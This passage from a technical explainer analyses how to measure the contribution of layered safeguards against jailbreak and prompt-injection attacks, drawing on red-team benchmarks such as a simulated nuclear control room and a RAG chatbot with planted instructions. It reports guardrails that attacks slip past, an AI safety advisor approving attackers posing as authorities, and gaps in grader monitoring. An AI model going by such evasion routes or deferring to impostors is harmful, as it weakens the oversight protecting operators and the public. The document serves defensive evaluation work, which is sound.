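For the second quantity, the researchers collected the 800 final prompts from all their attacks in one repetition and sent every prompt to every safeguard. On Vicuna, one of the unusual-text filters and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked a single prompt, so both passed on Vicuna's own answers. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800. An analyst who leaves out the undefended model can easily mistake safeguards that block few or no prompts for safeguards that share blind spots.

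Ranking layers by how many prompts they block can also put a less useful layer above a more useful one. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its outcomes had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model, because almost everything it blocked would have failed anyway. The second unusual-text filter blocked only 295, but its correlation with the undefended model was 0.520, because it stopped many prompts that would have succeeded.

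#### The assembled stack

To measure the third quantity, the researchers attacked the safeguards as one system. The next table compares the results with a prediction, the share of requests on which every safeguard in the stack failed when attacked separately.

| Stack | Predicted breach rate | Measured breach rate | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
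| Six without the guard model, Vicuna | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Two unusual-text filters, Vicuna | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Two probes, Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Six without the guard model, Llama-2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Every stack here did worse than expected from its layers' separate results, except the full stack on Vicuna, where breaches were too rare to compare. None of the four pairs the researchers attacked did better than its stronger member alone, so the second safeguard added overhead but no measurable protection.

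Chance in the attack probably explains much of the gap, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between safeguards. The prediction counts a request only if every separate attack on it succeeded, and an attack sometimes fails by chance. Without any safeguard, each run succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the joint pass-rate formula, two such runs would both succeed on only 67%. That 7-point drop is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs. It would also explain why the two unusual-text filters show a gap, even though they blocked almost none of this attack's prompts and so could rarely have interacted. Combining six separate attacks would lower the prediction even more.

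The study's results on harmless requests are better evidence of interaction because those prompts were fixed and no search was involved. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time on Vicuna, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. All seven combined refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The full stack also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts.

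This probably happens because some safeguards change what the others work with. The system prompt changes how the base model responds. The majority-vote defense changes the prompt itself, so the probes read the state of a model processing altered text. Order can matter for the same reason. Luo and Han found that one pair of defenses that modify the user's prompt reduced breaches by 21.9% in one order and 30.5% in the other.

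### One layer, several effects

The guard model was by far the strongest safeguard under the first attack, letting through only 3% of attempts, but it let through 19% under the second. That rise understates how much less the guard helped, because the second attack was also less successful without any safeguard, at 22% compared with 74% for the first. The guard's multiplier was therefore 0.04 under the first attack and 0.87 under the second. The second attack succeeded in 67 of 300 attempts without the guard and 58 with it, a difference that could be chance.

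The second attack had about a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget, so greater effort can't explain its success against the guard. The guard tended to classify the first attack's prompts as jailbreak attempts and the second attack's prompts as harmless.

The majority-vote defense's effect similarly depended on the model. On identical prompts, it lowered Vicuna's breach rate from 76% to 54%, while Llama-2's rate was 15% without it and 17% with it. The defense works only if altered copies of an attack usually fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that Llama-2's refusals may be so sensitive to small wording changes that the model answers the altered copies instead, but their data don't isolate this cause.

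A layer's coefficient therefore describes its effect for a particular stack, type of attacker, and model. Analysts should report all three with the coefficient.

It is unclear how far the specific figures apply to commercial systems. Both models are small and date from 2023, every attack was a single message, and the requests came from one benchmark. The prompt-level results come from only one of the three repetitions, and most of the labels came from an automated grader that made some errors. The method also works only where safeguards fail fairly often. Under the first attack, the guard model had too few failures to determine whether they coincided with those of other safeguards.

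#### A guardrail stack on two newer models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) used newer models and attacks of up to ten messages. It simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant, where five AI agents, all running on the same language model, operate the reactor. An attack succeeds if the simulated plant loses a critical safety function, such as the ability to remove heat from the core. The researchers could switch on a stack of ten guardrails, which include rules about who may order which actions. They could also remove the safety advisor, the agent that reviews the others' decisions.

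The next table gives the attack success rate without and then with the guardrail stack. Each rate in the first four rows comes from about 72 attack sessions.

| Starting condition | Advisor | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | on | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal operation | off | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | on | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
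| Coolant leak | off | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
| All sessions | both | 27.1% → 20.2% | 36.4% → 38.5% |

Overall, the guardrails lowered the success rate by 6.9 points on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. The increase has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is very weak evidence that the guardrails do harm. The first row is better evidence that the guardrails' effect differs between models, because the two changes there are 26.5 points apart, with a standard error of about 9. But that row is the most extreme of the four, and Lee and colleagues ran each model with only one random seed.

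They suggest that the guardrails act mainly when agents write their orders in a structured form, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote harmful instructions as ordinary prose that the guardrails didn't recognize.

The advisor also differed between the models. With the guardrails on and the plant running normally, adding the advisor cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% on GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Claude-based advisor approved many requests from attackers posing as authorities, while the GPT-based one vetoed the same requests. A single "advisor" column for both models would therefore combine two different layers.

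Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. Fifty succeeded against at least one model and none against all four. The researchers therefore describe the models' weaknesses as nearly disjoint and suggest that a panel of different models could protect a system well. But independent failures would produce about the same result. Each model failed in 9% to 12% of sessions, so by chance about 55 sessions would succeed against at least one model and almost none against all four. Each model faced each session only once, so the study lacks a baseline like Alotaibi and Ahmed's for how often a model fails the same session twice.

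The effects of other guardrails vary less between models. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), one guardrail improved the scores of all six models tested, by 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Safety instructions in the system prompt helped less than the guardrail on every model, and had little or inconsistent effect on the stronger models.

### Adding interaction terms

To represent overlap between F and C, an analyst can add the product of their columns to the contribution model:

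log p = α + β_F·F + β_C·C + β_FC·F·C.

The product is 1 only when both layers are on, so β_FC measures how far the pair departs from simple multiplication. With a correlation of 0.5 between the layers, the interaction multiplier is

(103 × 500) / (200 × 125) = 2.06.

The pair lets through about twice as many attacks as independent layers would, with a joint pass rate of 0.206 instead of 0.10. A multiplier below 1 would mean that the layers complement each other. The choice of scale also matters, since a log-odds model would give an interaction of 1.47 even if F and C were independent.

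To show whether two layers interact or their effects add, the data must include all four combinations, with both layers on, each on alone, and both off. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* removed defenses one family at a time, and acknowledges that this can't separate interactions from additive effects and that doing so would require testing every combination.

Estimating an interaction also takes more attacks than estimating a main effect. With 1,000 fresh attacks on each configuration, the 95% interval for the multiplier of 2.06 would run from about 1.6 to 2.7. On the log scale, the multiplier's standard error is twice that of F's effect on the bare model, so matching that precision would take four times as many attacks. Smaller overlaps take many more attacks to detect. If the true interaction were 1.2, a correlation of about 0.09, testers would need roughly 6,500 attacks on each configuration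 for an 80% chance of finding it. Replaying the same attacks on all four configurations would reduce that number.

The number of terms grows quickly as layers are added. With three layers, the base rate, three main effects, three pairs and one three-way combination make eight unknowns for eight configurations, so the model will fit any result and no configurations are left to check its predictions. Ten layers have 45 pairs. A reasonable compromise is to include only the pairs the analyst has reason to suspect, such as two classifiers trained on similar data, or a system prompt and the output classifier that reads the resulting answers.

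Adding an interaction changes the meaning of the other coefficients. If the columns contain 0 and 1, β_F becomes F's effect when C is off. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026), which studies how prompt wording affects a model's factual accuracy and deference, codes its settings as −1 and +1. Each main effect is then an average over the other settings. Both codings give the same predictions, but a reader who doesn't know which one the analyst used may misread the coefficients.

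A ridge penalty needs particular care with interactions because shrinking them toward zero moves the prediction toward independence, which usually makes the stack look safer than it is. Shrinking a layer's own effect toward zero is a cautious error, since it makes the layer look weaker. If earlier tests of similar pairs found overlap, the analyst can shrink the interaction toward the average found in those tests instead.

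If testers never ran both layers together, the analyst can still bound the number of attacks that would get past both. With pass rates of 0.4 and 0.25 and a bare model that answers 500 attacks per 1,000, the pair could let through between 0 and 125. The range narrows to between 50 and 125 if the attacks that each layer lets through overlap at least as much as chance would produce. Luo and Han's tests of two input guards show that this assumption can be wrong.

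### When to report a coefficient for each model

Interactions between layers and base models work the same way. Multiplying the guardrail column by a column for the base model gives each model its own guardrail effect. In the *NRT-Bench* results, the guardrail multiplier is 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini (rough 95% interval 0.55 to 1.00) and 1.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.86 to 1.31). A single pooled multiplier would be about 0.92. With that number, an operator using GPT-5.4-mini would probably underestimate the guardrail's benefit, and one using Claude Haiku 4.5 might expect a benefit that doesn't exist.

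Separate coefficients are safer when a layer is built for a specific model, as probes are, or runs on the base model, as the advisor does. They also make sense when the estimated effects have opposite signs, even if the evidence for the difference is only moderate. The PUA study fits its whole regression separately for each model, which avoids having to choose which coefficients the models share but leaves less data for each estimate.

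The same reasoning applies to different versions of one layer. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that adding example exchanges makes a system prompt safer if the prompt gives the model an identity, and less safe if it gives the model a task. If that is right, the two effects could cancel out in a single "system prompt" column that covers both kinds of prompt, and the examples would appear to have no effect.

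When there are many models and few breaches on each, separate estimates of a layer's effect on each model will be mostly noise. The analyst can instead estimate one general effect for the layer plus a penalized adjustment for each model, as suggested earlier for attack families. This works best with at least half a dozen models, since it is hard to estimate from two or three how much a layer's effect usually varies between models. A prediction for a model outside the record should account for that variation as well as the uncertainty in the general effect.

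## Errors in the pass-fail labels

The calculations so far assume that every recorded breach was real. A person or, far more often, another language model judges whether each answer was harmful. Mistakes in these judgments change the credit each layer gets, even when the attacks and configurations were well chosen.

### From an answer to a 0 or a 1

To label an answer pass or fail, testers need a rubric that defines harm, a threshold that turns scores into a verdict, and a grader to apply them. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of harm, an answer counts as a violation if either score is 2. An answer that condemns a crime but includes usable instructions is a violation, while a neutral answer with only background information is not.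 When nine people labeled the same 40 answers, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scores.

Other graders define success differently. StrongReject gives refusals a zero and rates the remaining answers on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and counts a total above 0.25 as at least a partial success. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six graders on the same human-labeled answers. One set had 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people had judged 73 of them successful attacks. Mu's published rates imply that JADES flagged 77 answers and got 16 labels wrong, while the grader from the JailbreakBench benchmark flagged 85 and got 48 wrong. Both totals are close to 73 because false alarms and missed breaches partly cancel out. These errors can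 still distort attribution, since the two kinds of mistake may fall on different configurations.

### Errors at the same rate everywhere

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real breaches that it labels as breaches. Its false-positive rate is the share of safe outcomes that it labels as breaches. If p is the true breach rate, the expected recorded rate is

recorded rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

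Suppose a filter cuts the true breach rate from 10% to 4%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The recorded rates are 10.8% and 5.5%, so the filter's multiplier appears to be 0.51 instead of 0.40.

False positives cause this error because they make up a larger share of the recorded breaches where real breaches are rare. Without them, missed breaches would shrink both rates by a tenth and leave their ratio at 0.40. The next table shows the results of applying the same grader to the invented deployment.

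| Configuration | True breaches per 1,000 attacks | Recorded breaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 460 |
| F | 200 | 196 |
| C | 125 | 130 |
| FC | 50 | 64 |
| SFC | 40 | 55 |

The true multiplier of the output classifier (C) is 0.25 throughout, but grading errors make it appear to be 0.28 on the bare model and 0.33 behind the input filter (F). An analyst would find an interaction of 1.16 between F and C and might conclude that they miss the same attacks, even though the layers are independent.

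Real graders can be much less accurate than this one. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared a jailbreak grader with human labels on 279 answers and found that it missed 14.8% of breaches and flagged 9.6% of safe answers as breaches. At those error rates, the filter's multiplier of 0.40 would be measured as 0.73.

Repeated attempts make false positives worse still. If testers try each request 50 times and count it as breached when the grader flags any answer, a false-positive rate of 2% would give a breach rate of 64% on a system that never produced a harmful answer. (This assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't for similar answers.)

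A regression on such labels also gives intervals that are too narrow. Valle, Tucker Lima and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in logistic regression due to imperfect diagnostic test results*, studied this problem for malaria tests by simulating 2,000 patients and four risk factors. The simulated test had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, close to the error rates in the example. Only 6% of ordinary log-odds regressions had 95% intervals that contained all four true effects, compared with the roughly 81% expected if each interval had 95% coverage and misses were independent.

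### Errors that differ between configurations

Grader errors make a useful layer look weaker than it is if the error rates are the same in every configuration, but can make it look either weaker or stronger if the rates differ. In the next table, the true breach rates remain 10% and 4%, and the grader's sensitivity remains 90%.

| False positives without the filter | False positives with the filter | Apparent multiplier |
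|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.51 |
| 2% | 8% | 1.04 |
| 8% | 2% | 0.34 |

In the second row, a filter that stops 60% of breaches seems to do nothing. In the last, it seems better than it is.

A grader with high overall accuracy can still record different breach rates for two systems whose true rates are equal. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true breach rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but it records rates of 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of breaches and wrongly flags 16% of safe answers on the first system, and catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

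Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule for differences in percentage points. Each configuration has a bias,

bias = false-positive rate × (1 − p) − miss rate × p,

and the error in the difference between two configurations is the difference between their biases. Even identical error rates produce different biases if p differs.

Crayton's own data come from a related problem. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer labeled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer's F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a score with a maximum of 1, was 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the user's prompt was worded. With 48 answers per wording, chance could account for much of that range. On 300 matched cases, a confident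 user raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one by the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points by the reference labels, and the true increase could be zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may be wrong too.

Layers could easily cause uneven errors because they change the kind of answer the grader reads. A system prompt may produce hedged, partly helpful replies where the bare model would have complied or refused outright. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two graders often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

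*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured such differences with 6,642 human labels. On answers to plain harmful requests, one widely used grader was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. These figures are low partly because people labeled only answers that another grader had already flagged, which excluded easy refusals. They are better evidence that accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer than that graders are useless in ordinary tests.

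*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports grading results from an actual set of layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the grader 6,474 pairs of identical requests with its randomness set to zero, and the two breach labels still differed in 4.7% of pairs. The grader also refused to score 240 of 8,003 answers. These refusals were concentrated among successful attacks, since a safety-trained model is more likely to refuse when the text is harmful.

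Counting abstentions as safe would have lowered the measured breach rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for every safeguard except the guard model, which had no abstentions under the strongest attack because it blocked nearly everything. The undefended model's breach rate would have fallen from 74% to 66% while the guarded model's stayed at 3%. This would have understated the guard model's effect as a 63-point reduction instead of 71.

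A human annotator, who saw neither the grader's label nor the safeguard, checked 618 answers and labeled 494 of them breaches, while the graders had labeled 402 as breaches. Most of these answers were sampled because the grader had abstained or given inconsistent labels, so the gap doesn't apply to the whole experiment. Using the human labels where they existed raised the breach rates by 0 to 6 points, depending on the safeguard.

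### Outcomes that no layer earned

Sometimes a response is correctly labeled harmless, but a defense is wrongly credited for it. Maple and colleagues point out that some attacks disguise a request in a form the model has to decode, and a model too weak to decode it responds harmlessly "for reasons unrelated to safety". This may partly explain why attacks based on encoding were among the least successful in their benchmark. Three of the eight models gave fewer violating answers under attack than to plain requests. The models may have misunderstood the disguised requests or recognized them as attacks, or the grader may have failed to decode the answers, and there is no way to tell which from the benchmark.

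In a contribution model, the base model's term includes attacks that were blocked by accident because the model didn't understand them. If the operator installs a more capable model with equally good safety training, breaches may rise because it understands more of the attacks. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the new model's safety training was worse.

Faults in the testing system can also look like breaches. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack financial-services guardrails at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their paper, *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, warns that an apparently successful attack can mean that the guardrail was unavailable, that a check let everything through when it failed, or that the grader scored a correct refusal as a breach.

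If the input filter in the invented deployment were down for 5% of the attacks and let them all through, its measured pass rate would rise from 0.40 to 0.43. If it blocked everything while down, the rate would fall to 0.38. Neither rate measures how well the filter detects attacks. An analyst should record attacks made during an outage under a separate configuration, with the filter off or unavailable, and report the outages alongside the pass rate, since real attackers can benefit from them too.

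Liu and colleagues give empty replies and unreadable grader outputs a placeholder score of "no breach", so that the attacking model can't earn a reward from a malfunction. They exclude these attempts from training and track them separately. Excluding them also matters for attribution, because leaving the placeholder scores in the record would credit the layers with blocks that never happened.

They also found that a grader can count an attack as successful when it caused a different breach from the one assigned. One of the researchers reviewed 274 recorded successes in which the grader's explanation suggested such a mismatch, and found that none had achieved the assigned goal. The team had selected these cases because they looked suspicious, so they don't show how common the problem is. If an attack with a different goal leads to an answer that leaks someone's phone number, that may still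 be a failure, but possibly of a different safeguard from the one under test.

### When breach rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that many published comparisons of breach rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a breach rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack. They hold that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions:

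- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying probabilities would support the claim if everyone knew them exactly. Comparing a rate for one try with a rate for the best of many tries fails here, much as it would be wrong to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.
- **Measurement validity:** each recorded rate accurately measures its probability. Uneven grading errors violate this condition, and so do test requests that aren't really harmful.

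One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The ten prompts in its political category were checked against OpenAI's policy. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable.

Harmless requests in the attack set make good layers look less effective. If a fifth of the requests are harmless and every configuration answers them, true success rates of 10% without the filter and 4% with it are measured as 28% and 23%, and the filter's multiplier appears to be 0.83 instead of 0.4. Blocking the harmless requests would improve the filter's score but make it a worse product.

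The argument weakens comparisons between papers more than comparisons between layers. An operator who replays the same attacks on the same system, with one layer on and then off, meets the first condition almost automatically, but still has to check the grader on both configurations to meet the second. A contribution model fitted to results pooled from several testing teams could easily fail both conditions. Adding a column for each team would only partly help if the teams' rubrics disagree more about some layers' answers than others'.

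(Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to attack testing that only looks for weaknesses. One confirmed breach proves that a breach is possible, whatever the rate.)

### Repairs

The easiest fix is to give identical answers the same label. Alotaibi and Ahmed decided each label by a majority of five votes and stored it with the exact text of the answer, so grader noise couldn't produce different labels for two safeguards that gave the same answer.

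Testers can also label a filter's fixed block message automatically instead of sending it to the grader. In the invented deployment, the grader is assumed to misread 2% of these messages. Automatic labeling removes those errors, so the recorded breaches with F on fall from 196 to 184 per 1,000. Dividing 184 by the bare model's 460 gives F's true multiplier of 0.40. The result is exact because F is assumed to block the same share of attacks whether or not the base model would have refused them.

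A second grader from another developer can label answers that the first grader left unscored. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the second grader labeled all 240 unscored answers and called 167 of them breaches. The human annotator checked 197 and agreed with the second grader on 77% of those. But agreement between graders is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found harmful requests on which several graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

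Human labels are therefore hard to avoid. The sample should be random within each configuration and include answers that the grader called safe, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal missed breaches. With the results, an analyst can reverse the earlier formula:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the filter example, this turns 10.8% and 5.5% back into 10% and 4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. In one of the paper's examples, getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 human-checked answers.

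When breaches are rare, checking a few hundred safe answers leaves the grader's false-positive rate too uncertain. If people check 200 safe answers and find that the grader flagged 4, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. The filter's corrected multiplier is 0.47 at the low end of that interval and 0.09 at the high end. Checking 2,000 safe answers and finding 40 flagged would narrow the multiplier's range to between 0.35 and 0.43. If the grader's error rates are the same in both configurations, its sensitivity cancels out of the multiplier, so most of the checking should go to safe answers.

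The human-checked answers used to estimate a grader's error rates also have to resemble the answers being corrected. Maple and colleagues report that their grader missed 16.4% of violating answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Using those rates to correct the benchmark's overall figure of 18.65% gives an impossible true rate of about minus 42%. The grader probably flagged a much smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark as a whole than in the human-labeled sample.

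Using one set of error rates for every configuration is risky for the same reason. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the resulting bias grows as the gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate shrinks. When one grader scored two models' answers to biology questions, that gap was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In Fiedler's tests, correcting two models' scores with the same error rates could make the worse model appear better with high confidence. Separate corrections avoid this but need more labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates takes about 292 safe answers per condition. Crayton's correction used 48 answers per condition and gave an interval from −15 to +20 points.

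An analyst can build the correction into the regression instead of applying it afterward. In the contribution model, p remains the true breach probability, but the log-likelihood uses the probability that a breach is recorded, which is sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p). Valle and colleagues describe versions in which the error rates are fixed, have a range of plausible values, or vary with the circumstances. The last version suits layered defenses best and requires human labels for a random subset of the same data. Using it on real malaria data, Valle and colleagues found a risk factor that the ordinary regression had missed.

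*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) offers an alternative that doesn't require a model of the grader's errors. Researchers select items at random for experts to label, and record each item's chance of selection. If that chance was one in ten, each error the experts find counts as ten in the regression. The corrected coefficients can be noisy when the sample contains few breaches.

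Without human labels, an analyst can still report bounds. To account for abstentions, the analyst can calculate the results twice, counting all abstentions as safe and then all as breaches. If the false-positive rate is the same in every configuration, it can't exceed the lowest recorded breach rate, assuming enough attempts to ignore chance. In the filter example that limit is 5.5%, so the true multiplier lies between 0 and 0.51, and the filter is at least as effective as it appears from the recorded rates. If the false-positive rate can differ between configurations, anywhere from 0 to 5%, and sensitivity is still 90%, the multiplier could be anything from 0.05 to 0.90.

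## Experiments that switch layers on and off

Most of the difficulties so far arise because the pass-fail results didn't come from a designed experiment. An operator with a test copy of its system can choose which layers are on and run the same attacks on each configuration.

### All eight configurations, or half of them

A test that covers all eight configurations of the invented deployment is a full factorial design. On the log scale, a layer's average effect is the average log breach count with the layer on minus the average with it off. For the system prompt (S), that comes to

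¼ × [ln(400/500) + ln(160/200) + ln(100/125) + ln(40/50)] = ln 0.8.

Each ratio compares two configurations that differ only in S. The same eight counts are also enough to compute the effects of the input filter (F) and the output classifier (C), all the interactions, and the Shapley value.

Using every configuration for every layer also improves precision. With 1,000 fresh attacks on each configuration, the 95% interval for S's multiplier would run from 0.70 to 0.91. If testers spent all 8,000 attacks on comparing FC with SFC, it would run from 0.65 to 0.98. (This advantage depends on S working about equally well everywhere. Otherwise the average may not describe the configuration the operator actually runs.)

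A half design tests only S, F, C and SFC. According to ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, the effect of layer S is half of (S − F − C + SFC), where each term in the parentheses is the result of that configuration. The last column of the table below assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the misses of F and C, which raises the breaches on SFC from 40 to about 82.

| Layer | Calculation on the log scale | Multiplier if layers are independent | Multiplier if F and C overlap |
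|---|---|---|---|
| S | ½ ln[(400 × 40) / (200 × 125)] | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| F | ½ ln[(200 × 40) / (400 × 125)] | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| C | ½ ln[(125 × 40) / (400 × 200)] | 0.25 | 0.36 |

When the layers are independent, four configurations recover all three multipliers. When they overlap, the system prompt seems to make breaches 15% more common, although its true multiplier is still 0.8. The figures for F and C remain correct as averages. For example, F's figure of 0.57 is the geometric mean of its multipliers without C (0.40) and behind C (0.82).

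S gets the blame because of which four configurations were tested. If "on" is +1 and "off" is −1, the column for S equals the product of the columns for F and C, so S's effect can't be distinguished from an interaction between F and C. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, explains that experimenters accept this when they expect interactions to be small, an assumption known as sparsity of effects. This assumption is risky for safeguards because they often miss the same attacks.

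Running the other four configurations (None, SF, SC and FC) corrects this. They give S a multiplier of 0.56, because the overlap now biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The geometric mean of 1.15 and 0.56 is the correct multiplier, 0.8, and their ratio, about 2.06, is the interaction between F and C.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a real system with its three defense layers switched on and off in all eight combinations. The system is a customer-support chatbot that answers from a library of documents, in which attackers can plant instructions. One layer screens the user's message, a second marks and scans the retrieved documents, and a third audits the answer. The figures are averages over three language models, with 284 test attacks.

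| Layers on | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Screen | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Document rules | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Audit | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Screen, document rules | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Screen, audit | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Document rules, audit | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Across all eight rows, the screen and the document rules have the same average multiplier, 0.60. An analyst with only the three single-layer rows and the last row would get 0.50 for the screen and 0.59 for the document rules, and would wrongly rank the screen first. The other four rows give 0.73 for the screen.

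Ahmed and colleagues claim that the layers together achieve more than the sum of their individual contributions. In percentage points they achieve less, since the individual reductions add up to 79.6 and the joint reduction is 60.1. The claim has some support on the log scale. Multiplying the three individual effects predicts a success rate of 17.3%, and the measured rate was 11.3%, though with 284 attacks chance could explain much of the gap.

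In the last column, the full stack blocks less than the 5.1% of harmless queries that the screen blocks alone. It should block at least as many, because the screen runs first and receives the same queries whether or not the other layers are on. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the document rules, which stop planted instructions before they reach the audit, but that wouldn't reduce the screen's own false alarms. An error or an unreported difference between the runs seems more likely.

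Full designs quickly become impractical as layers are added. Eight layers need 256 configurations, and most of that effort goes into measuring interactions among three or more layers. Sixteen well-chosen configurations can measure six layers' effects separately from all pairwise interactions, although some of those interactions can't be told apart from each other. ReliaWiki describes such a test of a car part, in which one result could have come from either of two pairs of factors. A follow-up test varied only one of the pairs and found no interaction, so the result was attributed to the other pair. Testers of AI defenses can likewise start with a fraction of the configurations and add more where a result is ambiguous.

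### What "off" means

These designs need an agreed definition of switching a layer off. Suppose the operator of the invented deployment disables C. If answers then go straight to the user, breaches rise from 40 to 160 per 1,000 attacks. If the system instead withholds any answer that no classifier has approved, breaches fall to zero, but the product becomes useless. A system prompt produces no verdict, so "off" could mean a blank prompt, a neutral one or last month's version.

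*Deletion Is Not Substitution*, which İpek Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Edip Gümüş first posted in October 2026 and later expanded, shows how much this can matter. They studied BARBICAN, a gateway their own research group built to sit between a language model and the outside tools it uses. The gateway has four documented tiers. The first applies fixed rules, and the second scores each input's similarity to known kinds of attack. The third sets two thresholds on that score, and the fourth, the arbitrator, is a small neural classifier that judges inputs that score between them. The gateway normally blocks any input that is still unresolved, a policy called failing closed.

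The benchmark had 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious. The gateway caught 80.7% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 4.2% of the harmless prompts. The arbitrator received 7,453 prompts, 96.8% of them attacks. The researchers then disabled the arbitrator in several ways. They also tried substitution, which keeps the arbitrator in place but replaces its verdicts with a constant.

| Change to the arbitrator | Treatment of its inputs | Decisions changed |
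|---|---|---|
| Off, failing open | leave review and face only the later checks | 674 |
| Off, failing closed | stay in review, and most are blocked | 135 |
| Off, with the gateway's own fallback | treated as malicious | 12 |
| Verdict fixed at "malicious" | all blocked | 12 |
| Verdict fixed at "benign" | released where the gateway's rules permit | 140 |

With the gateway's fallback, which treats everything as malicious, removing the arbitrator changed 12 decisions, stopping 12 attacks that the arbitrator had let through. A conventional test would have used the first row and credited the arbitrator with 673 detections. But that run also removed the inputs from review, so the rule that blocks unresolved cases no longer applied to them, and that rule had accounted for most of those detections.

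Fixing the arbitrator's verdict at "benign" in one run and "malicious" in another shows how many outcomes any arbitrator could change. The verdict matters only for inputs that the gateway would release if the verdict were "benign", because the gateway blocks all the others regardless. The "benign" run releases every input in that set, and the "malicious" run blocks them all. The two runs differed on 152 inputs, so no arbitrator could change more than 152 outcomes.

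All 152 were attacks. A classifier can do better than blocking everything only by releasing harmless inputs, and there were none it could release. About 237 harmless prompts also reached the arbitrator, but the gateway's other rules blocked them whatever the verdict. So even a perfect classifier in that position would have been no more accurate than one that always answered "malicious". This argument holds for any system in which a layer's verdicts affect only the inputs sent to it, a verdict affects release only through its label of "malicious" or "benign", and one input's result doesn't influence the next.

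Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested the prediction by improving the arbitrator. They first fixed a faulty setting that had garbled its input, which raised the chance that it would score a random attack above a random harmless prompt from 39% to 86%. The gateway nevertheless caught slightly fewer attacks, 80.3% instead of 80.7%, because the repaired arbitrator returned "benign" more often and this could release only attacks. They then replaced the arbitrator with a stronger public detector, Prompt Guard 2. It correctly identified 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them, and only 16 decisions changed. When they put the same detector in the second tier, where its scores helped determine which inputs went to review, 1,015 decisions changed, and the gateway caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts.

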